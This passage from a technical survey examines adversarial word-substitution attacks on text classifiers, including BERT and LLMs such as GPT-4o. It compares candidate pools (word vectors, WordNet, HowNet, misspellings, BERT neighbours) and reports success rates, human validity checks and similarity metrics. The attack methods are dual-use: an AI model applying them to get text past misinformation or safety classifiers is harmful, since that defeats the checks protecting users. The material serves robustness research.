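| Counter-fitted vectors | defines, determines, establishes | stake, betting, gambling, toys, jeux |
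| BERT with a gap | announced, named | google, first, larsen, 3rd, facebook |
| BERT with the word in place | announces, determines, specifies | reaches, draws, lays, stages, of |

About half of the vector candidates, including "jeux" (French for "games"), concern games or gambling. This suggests that the single vector for "sets" mixes the verb with sets in tennis and perhaps other games. Another ten of the 30 candidates are forms of "define", "determine" or "stipulate".

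The worst replacements came from BERT with the original word left blank. Headlines leave out small words, so nothing in "Second Private Team ___ Launch Date" shows that a verb is missing. The model produced words such as "first", "next" and "possible", which fit before "launch date" but leave the headline without a verb. When the original word, "sets", was kept in the input, most of the candidates were verbs and several were good.

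TextFooler, which uses the vector pool, replaced "Sets" with "Set". Its finished headline reads "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

### Character edits

Character edits create replacements by a rule for misspelling words, so they need no word list. The attacker deletes, inserts or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring ones. A single edit to "superb" can produce 337 candidates, from 6 deletions, 5 swaps, 150 replacements and 176 different insertions. One of them, "super", is a real word, but most of the others are strings that rarely or never appeared in the classifier's training data, so it may no longer recognise the word as praise.

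Readers can usually guess the intended word after a character edit, so the meaning survives. But the edit typically leaves an obvious misspelling, and Zang and colleagues point out that a defender can easily correct it. Occasionally an edit produces another word with a different meaning. In their example, deleting one letter turns "she" into "he", so a classifier that identifies a person's gender is right to change its answer.

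Lookalike and invisible characters avoid visible misspellings but are easy to undo. For Chinese text, *Expanding Scope* uses equivalents of misspelling, replacing words with others that sound or look similar.

### Whether sememes balance number and quality

Zang and colleagues argue that attackers can get as many candidates as they like from word vectors or language models by loosening the limits, but the quality of the candidates falls. Thesauruses give better words but too few. Zang and colleagues claim that HowNet offers a better balance between quality and quantity.

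To test this, they attacked BERT with three pools of replacement words, using the same search method, particle swarm optimisation, for each. The first pool took up to eight neighbours from a word-vector space and kept the four that a language model rated most likely in the sentence. The other two came from WordNet and HowNet. They ran the attacks on IMDB, on SST-2, which contains film-review sentences about 17 words long, and on SNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell below gives the average number of candidates per word, then the success rate.

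| Pool | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors with language model | 3.4; 93.6% | 3.3; 74.4% | 3.4; 53.1% |
| WordNet | 3.6; 96.2% | 3.1; 80.9% | 3.1; 62.6% |
| HowNet | 13.9; 98.7% | 11.0; 91.2% | 12.9; 78.9% |

HowNet offered the most candidates and had the highest success rate on all three datasets. It also needed fewer changes, with a modification rate of 8.2% on SST-2, against 9.2% for WordNet and 11.6% for word vectors. The number of candidates does not fully explain success, since WordNet offered slightly fewer than word vectors on SST-2 and SNLI but succeeded more often. WordNet's wrong-sense synonyms may be part of the reason, because a word further from the original meaning can more easily change the label.

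To assess quality, Zang and colleagues had three people label each of 200 altered SST-2 sentences. When the target was BERT, 72.0% of the sentences from the HowNet attack kept their original label, compared with 66.5% for a WordNet attack and 74.5% for the word-vector attack. These differences were not statistically significant. Zang and colleagues then loosened the limits on the word-vector attack, allowing 20 neighbours at up to twice the distance and keeping ten. Its success rate on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of sentences that kept their original label fell to 56.5%, significantly lower than for the HowNet attack.

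This supports the claim that loosening a vector pool reduces validity and that HowNet can supply more candidates without the same loss. It is weaker evidence about the pools themselves, because the attacks that people judged also used different search methods. Sentiment labels also cannot reveal HowNet's typical fault, because replacing "pie" with "ham" does not change the sentiment of a film review. In SNLI the same swap could change the correct answer, since "A woman eats a pie" may follow from a description when "A woman eats a ham" does not. Zang and colleagues did not have people check the SNLI texts, so some of HowNet's lead there may come from swaps that changed the correct label.

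The printed examples show that word vectors, WordNet and HowNet all supply replacements of uneven quality. One review originally began "One of the worst films". The word-vector attack changed "worst" to "biggest", the WordNet attack changed it to "tough", and the HowNet attack changed it to "seediest". Only "seediest" is still clearly an insult. But in another review, the HowNet attack changed "best" to "bestest" and "full of dread" to "ample of dread".

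### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee asked a more basic question, whether attacks that claim to use synonyms really do. They started from news items that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. For each word it had replaced, they generated 30 candidates from each of three pools and sorted them automatically into five types with the help of WordNet:

- synonyms in the sense that the sentence uses
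- synonyms in another sense
- other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend"
- antonyms
- everything else

| Average per 30 candidates | Right sense | Wrong sense | Other forms | Antonyms | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT with a gap | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT with the word in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

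An average of 0.22 means that at most about one list in five contained a synonym with the right sense. For BERT with a gap, at most one in twelve did. Antonyms were rarer than the restaurant example might suggest, possibly because news items contain many names and nouns that have no opposite.

A shorter list of replacement words would contain fewer bad candidates, but Chiang and Lee note that it often lowers the attack's success rate, so attackers rarely use one.

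PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, replaced about 26,600 words in 4,140 altered news items. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong one. A separate count in the paper's appendix, which also allows for antonyms and unrelated words, gives 16.2% and 73.2%. The exact shares are uncertain because a program identified the intended sense of each word, and such programs often make mistakes. But the altered texts printed in the paper leave little doubt about the problem. In one of them, a scientist who analysed a politician's blood has instead "analyzed his lineage".

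The "everything else" column is harder to interpret. Chiang and Lee treat a WordNet listing as a minimum requirement for a valid replacement, and they did not ask people to judge the rest. That requirement is too strict. For example, WordNet does not list "announces" as a synonym of "sets", but the word fits the headline, and the news item later says that the team has "officially announced" the date.

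*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) reports similar cases from a survey about a program that suggests replacement words. For two sentences, none of the program's three best suggestions appeared in the answer key, yet 90.9% and 86.4% of respondents preferred them to the key's answers. Some of the 27 to 29 leftover candidates are therefore usable, but most of those printed for "sets", including "larsen" and "facebook", are not.

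### What the usual constraints let through

Attackers rely on constraints to remove bad candidates, but these constraints do not change the mix much. Of the words that TextFooler wrote into the news items after all its checks, Chiang and Lee classed 0.8% as right-sense synonyms, 3.3% as wrong-sense synonyms, 5.0% as other forms of the original word and 90.9% as none of these. The unfiltered vector lists contain almost the same share of this last group.

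They then tested how well a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new words separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of unwanted word. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, as expected of vectors designed to keep opposites apart. It was at least 0.90 for random words but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms.

For other forms of the same word, the result was 0.43, worse than guessing, because these forms lie closer to the original than true synonyms do. Raising the minimum similarity therefore tends to keep "recommends" and throw out "commend". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which compares longer stretches of text, did not catch the antonyms either, because they lowered its score about as much as synonyms did.

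The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most of the wrong verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported 0.97 errors per item. This explains why a stricter version of TextFooler, which combines a high minimum cosine with LanguageTool, still changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

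### Pools in the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still take replacement words from the older sources, often against much newer classifiers. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, take candidates from WordNet, trying the closest synonym first, and also test a masked language model as an alternative. With WordNet and no limit on the number of changed words, their attacks fooled a Llama 3 classifier on 97% to 100% of IMDB reviews. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) also uses WordNet. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses the most likely words from a masked language model and can also delete a word, even though this may break the grammar.

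Synonym replacement also works against general-purpose language models used as classifiers. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong et al., 2026) picks synonyms at random and keeps only those with the right part of speech. With 50 queries per text, it fooled GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR sentences and changed 19.8% of the words. Against BERT, the figures were 90.7% and 14.0%. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) prepares altered texts using other classifiers, then tries up to ten on the target. It reports success rates against GPT-3.5 of 64.4% on Yelp and 32.3% on AG News.

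Some attacks merge pools. *MSCR* (2025), for instance, combines word vectors, WordNet and a third source to disrupt language models' mathematical reasoning.

Large language models can supply the candidate replacements. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) keeps the usual ranking of words by importance but asks a language model for synonyms. It argues that older methods ignore word senses and tenses, and describes the model's synonyms as typically valid and natural.

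*Conceptizer* (2026) does not present an attack, but it uses a prompt of this kind. A language model is given the sentence with one word marked and told to list up to 15 single words that could replace it with the same meaning and grammatical form, excluding direct antonyms. In principle this avoids most of the faults above, because the sentence shows which sense is meant and the rules exclude "bad" for "good" and "voted" for "vote". But the prompt also allows looser near-synonyms, because a second language model checks the list afterwards. An attacker who skipped that check would let some of them into the text.

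Other recent attacks have a language model rewrite the whole text instead of using a word list. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that older word-level attacks need probabilities that modern language models do not expose. Its attack changes a text's structure as well as individual words. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.3 paraphrases true and deceptive statements to make a classifier mistake one kind for the other. The model gets up to ten attempts per statement, and its prompt includes its earlier versions and the classifier's feedback.

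Each attempt is in effect one candidate for the entire text. The prompt instructs the model to preserve the meaning and write naturally, but this instruction does not filter out bad paraphrases, and even a fluent paraphrase can change the meaning. Zang and colleagues warned in 2019 that paraphrases usually look very different from the original and may not keep its label.

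## Why attacks merge several pools

Suppose an attacker may replace four words in a text and has a pool with five candidates for each. Every position has six options, counting the original word, so there are 6^4 = 1,296 possible versions of the text. If the attacker merges three such pools that share no candidates, every position has 16 options and there are 16^4 = 65,536 possible versions.

Of these versions, 61,650 (94%) combine words from at least two pools, such as a thesaurus synonym in one position and a misspelling in another. Used separately, the three pools could produce only 3,886 versions, counting the original and 1,295 altered texts from each pool.

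### Whether a larger pool always helps

An exhaustive search, which tests every version, succeeds at least as often with a merged pool as with any one of its parts, because the merged pool can produce every text that the single pool can. If one of those texts fools the classifier and passes the constraints, the search will still find it.

Practical attacks test only a small part of the set, so they have no such guarantee. In the earlier invented review, "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb", the greedy search replaced "superb" with "terrific" because that lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.71, the lowest of any candidate. It then flipped the label by replacing "acting". Suppose a second pool adds "great", which lowers the probability to 0.69. The search now replaces "superb" with "great" and never revisits that choice. If no replacement for "acting", "plot" or "drags" flips the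 label in combination with "great", the attack fails on a review where it succeeded with the smaller pool.

A query limit can also undo the gain from merging pools. With 100 queries for a 20-word review, the greedy attack uses one on the original and 20 on deletions, which leaves 79. That is enough to try every candidate for 15 words if each word has five candidates, but for only five words if each has 15.

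### How TextBugger, PWWS and SemAttack mix sources

TextBugger, an attack from 2018, finds the words that matter most to the classifier and replaces them with misspellings or with neighbours from a word-vector space. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, list five character edits that they used in their version of it:

- inserting a space into a word of fewer than six letters, as in "hu ge"
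- deleting a character
- replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing a character with one that looks similar, such as "o" with "0"
- swapping two characters in a word of more than four letters

Synonyms and misspellings complement each other. A spelling checker can undo "hu ge" but isn't designed to change a correctly spelled synonym. Misspellings are available for words that have no good synonym.

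PWWS combines WordNet synonyms with named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like). For each name in the text, it adds as a candidate the one name of the same type that is most common in texts with other labels. PWWS then measures how much the original label's probability drops when an unknown word replaces each word, and how much it drops when the word's best candidate does. It ranks the words by the product of these two drops.

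A pool of names gives the attacker substitutes for words that have none in a thesaurus, and the result is usually grammatical. But replacing "Boston" with "Baghdad" in a news item changes the reported facts, even if the topic stays the same.

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) merged three pools. The first contains TextBugger-style misspellings. The second contains WordNet synonyms, restricted to the most common part of speech among the word's listed synonyms. The third uses vectors from BERT, which change with the sentence a word appears in, unlike older word vectors, which are fixed.

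To build the third pool, Wang and colleagues took up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 common words, which yielded about 2.2 million vectors. For a word in the text under attack, they find the 700 nearest vectors and keep any word that appears among them more than eight times. The pool for "experienced" includes "saw" and "encountered" when the text is "what I've experienced here", but "skilled" and "trained" when it is "experienced sales rep".

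The three pools offer different words. In a review that calls a hotel "good", the misspellings include "gopd" and "6ood", WordNet gives "estimable", "adept" and "full", and the BERT vectors give "spacious" and "wonderful". In a restaurant review, WordNet's candidates for "ordered" include "ordain" and "regulate", while the BERT vectors give "ate" and "tasted". "Ate" fits the review well, although ordering a meal is different from eating it.

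SemAttack is a white-box attack and doesn't try candidates one at a time. It adds a small shift e* to the vectors that represent the text inside the classifier, and adjusts this shift step by step to minimise

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term is the size of the shift. The second, g(x′), is the original class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, with a set minimum, so it falls as the altered text x′ gets closer to a wrong label. The constant c sets the weight on fooling the classifier. After each step, the attack replaces every shifted vector with the nearest option in the merged pool, which is often the original word. A larger pool therefore needs no extra queries. The attack stops after at most 100 steps.

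### What the merged pool gained

Wang and colleagues ran SemAttack against BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in order, using each pool alone and all three together. The table gives the success rate, then the share of words changed. This version of Yelp has five classes, one for each star rating.

| Pool | Candidates per word | BERT, Yelp | BERT, SNLI | LSTM, Yelp | LSTM, SNLI |
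|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 5.03 | 42.4%; 4.7% | 21.2%; 13.1% | 67.2%; 14.7% | 53.8%; 23.9% |
| WordNet | 2.38 | 84.6%; 6.7% | 53.8%; 14.8% | 47.9%; 10.4% | 40.7%; 21.4% |
| BERT vectors | 4.46 | 91.3%; 4.7% | 90.2%; 15.3% | 67.3%; 15.1% | 76.5%; 30.9% |
| All three | 11.87 | 97.6%; 4.3% | 92.6%; 15.6% | 88.1%; 19.2% | 86.2%; 39.0% |

The merged pool had the highest success rate in all four tests. Its gain over the best single pool was small where that pool already succeeded on nine texts in ten, but reached 21 points against the LSTM on Yelp. Merging did not reliably reduce the number of changes. On Yelp, the attack with the merged pool changed a slightly smaller share of the words against BERT but a clearly larger share against the LSTM.

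Merging pools helped less consistently when the attacker had no access to the target's internals. Wang and colleagues trained a copy of the target on its output probabilities, attacked the copy, and tried the same texts on the target. Against BERT on Yelp, attacks using the BERT vectors alone succeeded 68.4% of the time, and attacks using the merged pool succeeded 67.5% of the time. The search had optimised its choices for the copy, so a choice that worked better on the copy could work worse on the target.

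In a stricter test, the attacker could not query the target and instead reused SNLI texts written to fool BERT. Against the larger of two DeBERTa models, misspellings alone succeeded 90.5% of the time and the merged pool 82.7%. But misspellings had fooled BERT on only 21.2% of texts, so the 90.5% is very unlikely to be a share of all texts. If both rates count only the texts that had already fooled BERT, misspellings would fool DeBERTa on about 19 of every 100 original texts and the merged pool on about 77.

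An attack can also merge pools instead of loosening the limits on one. SemAttack's three pools together offered about 12 candidates per word, a quarter of the 48 that BERT-Attack takes from a single language model. When neither attack had access to the model's internals, BERT-Attack's success rate against BERT on Yelp was 95.4%, and SemAttack's was 67.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT-Attack's much larger number of candidates, which sometimes include antonyms.

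Attacks also merge pools because a defence may cover only one kind of change. For example, some defences convert likely misspellings to a common form before the text reaches the classifier. An attacker who can also substitute synonyms can get around these defences.

### Mixed pools in Chinese

SemAttack's Chinese version uses look-alike and sound-alike characters instead of misspellings. Both kinds often cause real typing errors, and *Expanding Scope* uses them too. The look-alikes come from a list covering more than 9,000 characters. The attack takes at most five sound-alikes per character, because many characters share a pronunciation.

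SemAttack merges look-alike and sound-alike characters with synonyms from a Chinese WordNet and neighbours from a Chinese BERT. WordNet provides an average of only 0.27 candidates per character, compared with 8.53 from the look-alikes and sound-alikes and 17.06 from BERT. In one headline about overseas students, the attack replaced 什 with the sound-alike 甚. Readers can still understand this common slip in writing the word for "what", but the classifier changed the headline's label from education to entertainment news.

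In white-box attacks on Chinese news headlines, look-alikes and sound-alikes together fooled BERT 96.6% of the time, BERT neighbours 95.0%, and all sources combined 99.0%. The combined attack changed 15.1% of the characters, compared with 20.1% for look-alikes and sound-alikes and 17.4% for BERT neighbours. When the attacker had to work through a copy of the target, the success rates were 52.3%, 55.9% and 58.6%, in the same order. Wang and colleagues did not test look-alikes and sound-alikes separately, so their results don't show how much mixing those two helps.

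The pools also fail in different ways. One headline mentions a US visa officer, and the first character of the Chinese name for the United States is 美. The typing-error pool includes 镁, the character for magnesium, as a substitute, which most readers would recognise as a slip. The BERT pool includes 英, which would make the officer British and change the headline's meaning without making it look suspicious.

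### The argument that merging costs imperceptibility

The case against merging has three premises:

1. The search chooses candidates by their effect on the classifier, not by how well they fit the text.
2. The added pools contain a larger share of poor substitutes than the first pool did.
3. The constraints fail to remove many of these.

If all three hold, merging puts more poor words into the finished texts. Suppose a pool has five candidates for a word, two of them poor, and the attacker adds ten more, eight of them poor. The share of poor candidates rises from 40% to 67%. If the constraints then remove half of the poor candidates and none of the good ones, four candidates remain without merging, one of them poor, and ten remain with merging, five of them poor. A search that selects candidates without regard to quality would then pick a poor word 50% of the time, up from 25%.

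The first premise is true of many attacks. In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues apply their attack to the sentence "The strategic value of information technology is flawed". Of the replacements for "value", "love" had the greatest effect on the classifier. The attack did not need it, because replacing "information technology" with "computer science" was enough to change the label.

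However, the premise describes a design choice. An attacker can collect several successful texts and keep the one that reads best, as TextFooler does on a small scale when several candidates flip the label. In principle, an exhaustive search with a perfect judge of quality could only benefit from a merged pool, because the best successful version of any text that the single pool could already attack would be at least as good as before. Merging lowers the quality of these texts only if the attacker picks a worse version than the best one from the single pool.

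Whether the second premise holds depends on which pool the attacker adds. Chiang and Lee found that most candidate lists contain few synonyms in the right sense; but the type of error differs between lists. Adding a loose word-vector pool to WordNet would probably make the combined pool worse. Good misspellings would make the text look less tidy but preserve its meaning better than many of WordNet's suggestions.

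The best direct evidence for the premise comes from enlarging a single pool. Zang and colleagues found, with both BERT and an older network, that loosening the limits on a word-vector pool raised the success rate, but fewer texts kept their original label.

As for the third premise, similarity scores and grammar checkers let many bad candidates through, but they also stop some. Morris tried to get texts with three antonyms past two similarity models, and succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks did under the same limits.

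The three premises leave out an effect in the opposite direction. A candidate that lowers the original label's probability further may flip the label on its own, so the attack can leave other words unchanged. Even if that candidate is a poor replacement, it may damage the text less than four mediocre ones would.

### WordNet with and without HowNet

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, compared a single pool with a merged one under the same search. Their attack, BU-SPO, works as follows:

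1. It joins each word to the next one and looks the pair up in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms, these become the candidates and the attack does not look for replacements for the two words separately.
2. Otherwise, it merges the word's candidates from WordNet and HowNet and keeps those with the same part of speech. A HowNet word qualifies if it shares at least one sememe with the original. This is looser than the rule of Zang and colleagues, under which all the sememes of a sense must match.
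3. If the word is a name, it adds the most common name of the same type from texts with other labels, as PWWS does.
4. For each word or pair, it keeps only the candidate that lowers the original label's probability most.
5. It tries each of these replacements alone. If none flips the label, it keeps the most effective one and tries it together with each of the others, and so on for up to 20 replacements.

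Replacing pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) as units prevents the attack from breaking up fixed phrases. An attack that replaces single words may turn "New York" into "Fresh York" and "primary school" into "major school", while BU-SPO can use "Empire State" and "elementary school".

Another version, BU-SPOF, adds a semantic filter. It collects the successful texts with the fewest replacements and returns the one that the Universal Sentence Encoder scores as most similar to the original. In one news item about executives' pay, either of two replacements was enough to change the label from business to science and technology. The filter returned the text with "Empire State" (similarity 0.9877) rather than the one with "AFP" (0.9724).

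To isolate the effect of the pool, Yang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions that replace only single words. U-SPO uses WordNet alone, and HU-SPO uses WordNet and HowNet. The targets were small networks from before BERT, namely LSTMs, a Bi-LSTM (which processes the text in both directions) and CNNs (which detect short patterns of adjacent words or characters). Yahoo! Answers contains questions and answers of about 32 words on ten topics. In each cell below, the first figure is for WordNet alone and the second is for the merged pool.

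| Dataset and target | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 95.58%; 100% | 4.50; 2.07 | 0.9921; 0.9945 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 98.90%; 100% | 4.24; 2.28 | 0.9881; 0.9934 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 90.80%; 98.65% | 6.21; 2.67 | 0.9804; 0.9922 |
| AG News, CNN | 85.76%; 92.77% | 4.82; 4.16 | 0.8928; 0.9028 |
| AG News, LSTM | 81.07%; 88.40% | 5.97; 5.74 | 0.8585; 0.8622 |
| AG News, character CNN | 80.70%; 92.17% | 4.39; 3.41 | 0.9350; 0.9416 |
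| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 70.27%; 90.14% | 2.78; 1.85 | 0.8176; 0.7969 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 67.92%; 87.95% | 2.98; 2.28 | 0.8048; 0.7735 |
| Yahoo! Answers, character CNN | 97.59%; 98.91% | 1.04; 1.02 | 0.9020; 0.8861 |

With the merged pool, the success rate rose and the number of changed words fell in all nine tests. Similarity rose slightly on IMDB and AG News but fell against all three targets on Yahoo! Answers. On that dataset, the pool mattered far more than the search. PWWS succeeded on 68.39% of the texts against the CNN, the better search in U-SPO added about two points, and adding HowNet to the pool added another 20.

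Although the attack made fewer changes, the similarity lost per changed word, a rough measure of the damage each change does, rose in eight of the nine tests. On IMDB with the CNN, it rose from 0.0018 to 0.0027, but the attack made fewer than half as many changes, so the total loss shrank. On Yahoo! Answers with the CNN, it rose from 0.066 to 0.110, and the total loss grew even though the number of changes fell from 2.78 to 1.85.

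Part of the drop in similarity on Yahoo! Answers may come from averaging over more texts. The merged attack fooled the CNN on an extra 20% of texts, presumably harder ones. If the average covers only successful attacks, and similarity stayed at 0.8176 on the texts where WordNet alone had succeeded, an average of 0.72 on the extra texts would explain the whole drop.

This explanation fails for the character CNN. The attack's success rate against it rose by only 1.3 points, so for the explanation to hold, the extra texts would need an average similarity of about −0.29, which is implausible for texts with one or two changed words. Both versions of the attack changed about one word per text, so the merged attack's replacement words must have been further from the originals on average.

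Yang and colleagues did not run their search with HowNet alone, so their comparison doesn't show whether merging itself helped. HowNet beat WordNet in Zang and colleagues' experiments, so much of HU-SPO's success may come from HowNet rather than from the combination. Zang and colleagues' attack, which uses only HowNet, had a higher similarity on AG News than any version of BU-SPO, at 0.9175 against the CNN and 0.9056 against the LSTM, but it also used a different search and different software.

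Adding bigrams to HU-SPO changed little. Similarity rose by at most 0.005, and the success rate fell by up to 2.4 points. The success rate can fall because a synonym for a word pair replaces the single-word candidates, so BU-SPO, the version with bigrams, lacks some of HU-SPO's options.

The semantic filter had a larger effect, raising similarity in all nine tests. For the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, similarity rose from 0.8017 to 0.8292, which is higher than U-SPO's 0.8176. This suggests that merging need not reduce similarity if the attacker also selects for it. However, Yang and colleagues did not give U-SPO the same filter, which a fair comparison would require.

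The published procedure uses the filter only to choose among texts that already fool the classifier, so the filter should not change the success rate. But the reported rates with and without it differ by up to 2.9 points, which suggests how much chance or unreported differences may affect the figures. The 20-point gain from HowNet is far larger than that, but the differences between HU-SPO and BU-SPO are small enough that they may have the same causes.

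Yang and colleagues did not have readers judge the texts, and the examples they printed vary in quality. Replacing "information technology" with "IT" is hard to fault. "Prostatic adenocarcinoma" is close in meaning to "prostate cancer" but odd in a layperson's question, and "did an excellent duty with the cinematography" is not idiomatic English. The attack also replaced "Bush" with "Dubyuh" in "Why did president Bush get his Masters degree?", a spelling of George W. Bush's nickname that would make most readers pause.

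### How readers judged merged and single pools

The closest comparison judged by readers comes from Adversarial GLUE, a collection of adversarial texts for testing language models. Wang and colleagues ran CompAttack, a white-box attack that merges misspellings, WordNet synonyms and words with nearby BERT vectors, much as SemAttack does. They also ran four attacks that each draw on one source, with TextBugger limited to character edits.

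A text went to human readers only if it fooled three different models and had no more than 15% of its words changed. Five readers then labelled it, and it passed if at least four chose the original label. The table shows the share of texts that passed, calculated from the published rejection rates.

| Attack and source | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompAttack, merged | 50% | 17% | 41% | 29% | 26% |
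| TextBugger, misspellings | 78% | 65% | 74% | 46% | 55% |
| TextFooler, word vectors | 37% | 22% | 43% | 25% | 29% |
| BERT-Attack, language model | 48% | 20% | 32% | 24% | 17% |
| Attack of Zang and colleagues, HowNet | 35% | 23% | 33% | 28% | 29% |

SST-2 is the sentiment task. In MNLI and RTE, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

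On every task, readers accepted a far larger share of the texts with only misspellings than of CompAttack's texts, as one would expect if adding synonyms to misspellings changes the meaning. CompAttack scored higher than all three attacks that replace whole words on SST-2 and QNLI but lower than all three on MNLI, so merging did not consistently lower acceptance. CompAttack's misspellings may have raised its scores, and its search also differed from the others, so the table doesn't show the effect of merging alone.

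Merging also did not guarantee a high success rate. Before any filtering, CompAttack fooled the models on 31.9% of SST-2 texts, compared with 88.1% for TextBugger, and TextBugger also had a higher success rate on the other four tasks.

These readers judged only validity. For SemAttack, Wang and colleagues used 100 Yelp reviews and had five people rate the language quality of each altered text from 1 to 5. The merged attack averaged 3.52, BERT-Attack 3.51 and TextFooler 3.36. The gap between the first two is negligible, given standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.6. The raters saw no texts from SemAttack's single pools, so we don't know whether merging lowered the quality.

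### Merging in recent attacks

Some recent attacks, including MSCR and BeamAttack, still merge pools. HQA-VLAttack instead takes candidates from counter-fitted vectors and uses BERT only for words that have no such vector.

Other attacks still use one source, with the design effort going into the search. LEAP (2023), one of TextAttack's ready-made attacks, takes only WordNet synonyms and searches with a variant of particle swarm optimisation.

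A single small pool can be enough when the target is easy to fool. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) starts from the text "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." and makes 12 versions, each with one word replaced by a WordNet synonym. About nine in ten of these fooled a BERT classifier, including "hapless stability" and "short stability". But only one of the 12 fooled RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

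## What similarity scores and other automatic measures capture

Most claims that an attack goes unnoticed rest on automatic measures, each of which stands in for a single component of imperceptibility.

| Measure | What it computes | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Modification rate | Share of words changed | Size of the change |
| Levenshtein distance | Number of characters edited | Closeness in spelling |
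| BLEU | Short runs of words that both texts share | Closeness in wording |
| Sentence similarity | Angle between vectors for the two texts | Meaning preservation |
| BERTScore | How well each word matches a word in the other text | Meaning preservation |
| Perplexity | How poorly a language model predicts the text | Grammaticality, lack of suspicion |
| Grammar-checker errors | Errors in the altered text minus errors in the original | Grammaticality |

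None of the measures in the table captures validity. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that only people can decide whether a text has kept its label.

### Counting changes

The modification rate does not measure what the new words mean. Replacing "superb" in the invented review "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb" changes one word in eight, or 12.5%, whether the new word is "terrific" or "terrible".

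BLEU, a measure from machine translation, has the same fault. For two texts of equal length, the formula is

BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the altered text that also occur in the original. If only "superb" changes, the four shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU is 0.84. If only "acting" changes, they are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and BLEU falls to 0.59. More runs pass through a word near the middle of a sentence than through the last one, so the score depends on where the change falls but not on which word the attacker put there.

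Some researchers combine several measures into one. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) defines the BODEGA score, which tests attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation:

BODEGA score = success × semantic score × character score

Success is 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. According to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), the semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, and the character score comes from the Levenshtein distance. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The final figure is the average over all attacked texts.

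Very different attacks can get the same combined score. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 90% of texts, with a semantic score of 0.6 and a character score of 0.8 each time. Another succeeds on 60% of texts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.432 for both, although the second attack preserves the meaning much better.

An attack can also score well on automatic measures but very poorly with human judges. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports a manual evaluation in which people judged that only 7% of the attack's altered texts preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper suggests that this happened because the masked language model supplied antonyms and the attack deleted words. The evaluated texts all came from a fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted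 a classifier trained to resist attacks, so the attack may do less damage to meaning on other datasets or against other classifiers.

### Cosine similarity of sentence vectors

A sentence encoder is a model trained to turn a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The Universal Sentence Encoder produces 512 numbers per text, but three are enough to show the similarity calculation. Suppose the original text has the vector u = (2, 1, 2) and the altered text has the vector v = (2, 2, 1).

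1. Multiply the matching numbers and add the results: 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8.
2. Find the length of each vector: √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 for u, and also 3 for v.
3. Divide the sum by the product of the lengths: 8 / (3×3) = 0.89.

The cosine similarity is 0.89. Some papers instead use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.11 here. Morris reports that TextBugger requires a similarity of at least 0.8 and TextFooler only 0.5, so this text would meet both thresholds.

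The distance also depends on the attack's other rules. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by the smallest distance at which an attack could fool the classifier, the correlations between the TextFooler and BAE rankings were only 0.03 to 0.17. They attribute this to the attacks' different rules for choosing candidates.

### One opposite word in a long text

A simplified encoder shows why a sentence score can miss a reversal of meaning. Suppose it adds up one vector per word. Every neutral word contributes (1, 0), "good" contributes (1, 1) and "bad" contributes (1, −1). A text of n words that includes "good" then has the vector (n, 1), and replacing "good" with "bad" turns it into (n, −1). Their cosine similarity is

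(n² − 1) / (n² + 1)

| Words in the text | Similarity after "good" becomes "bad" |
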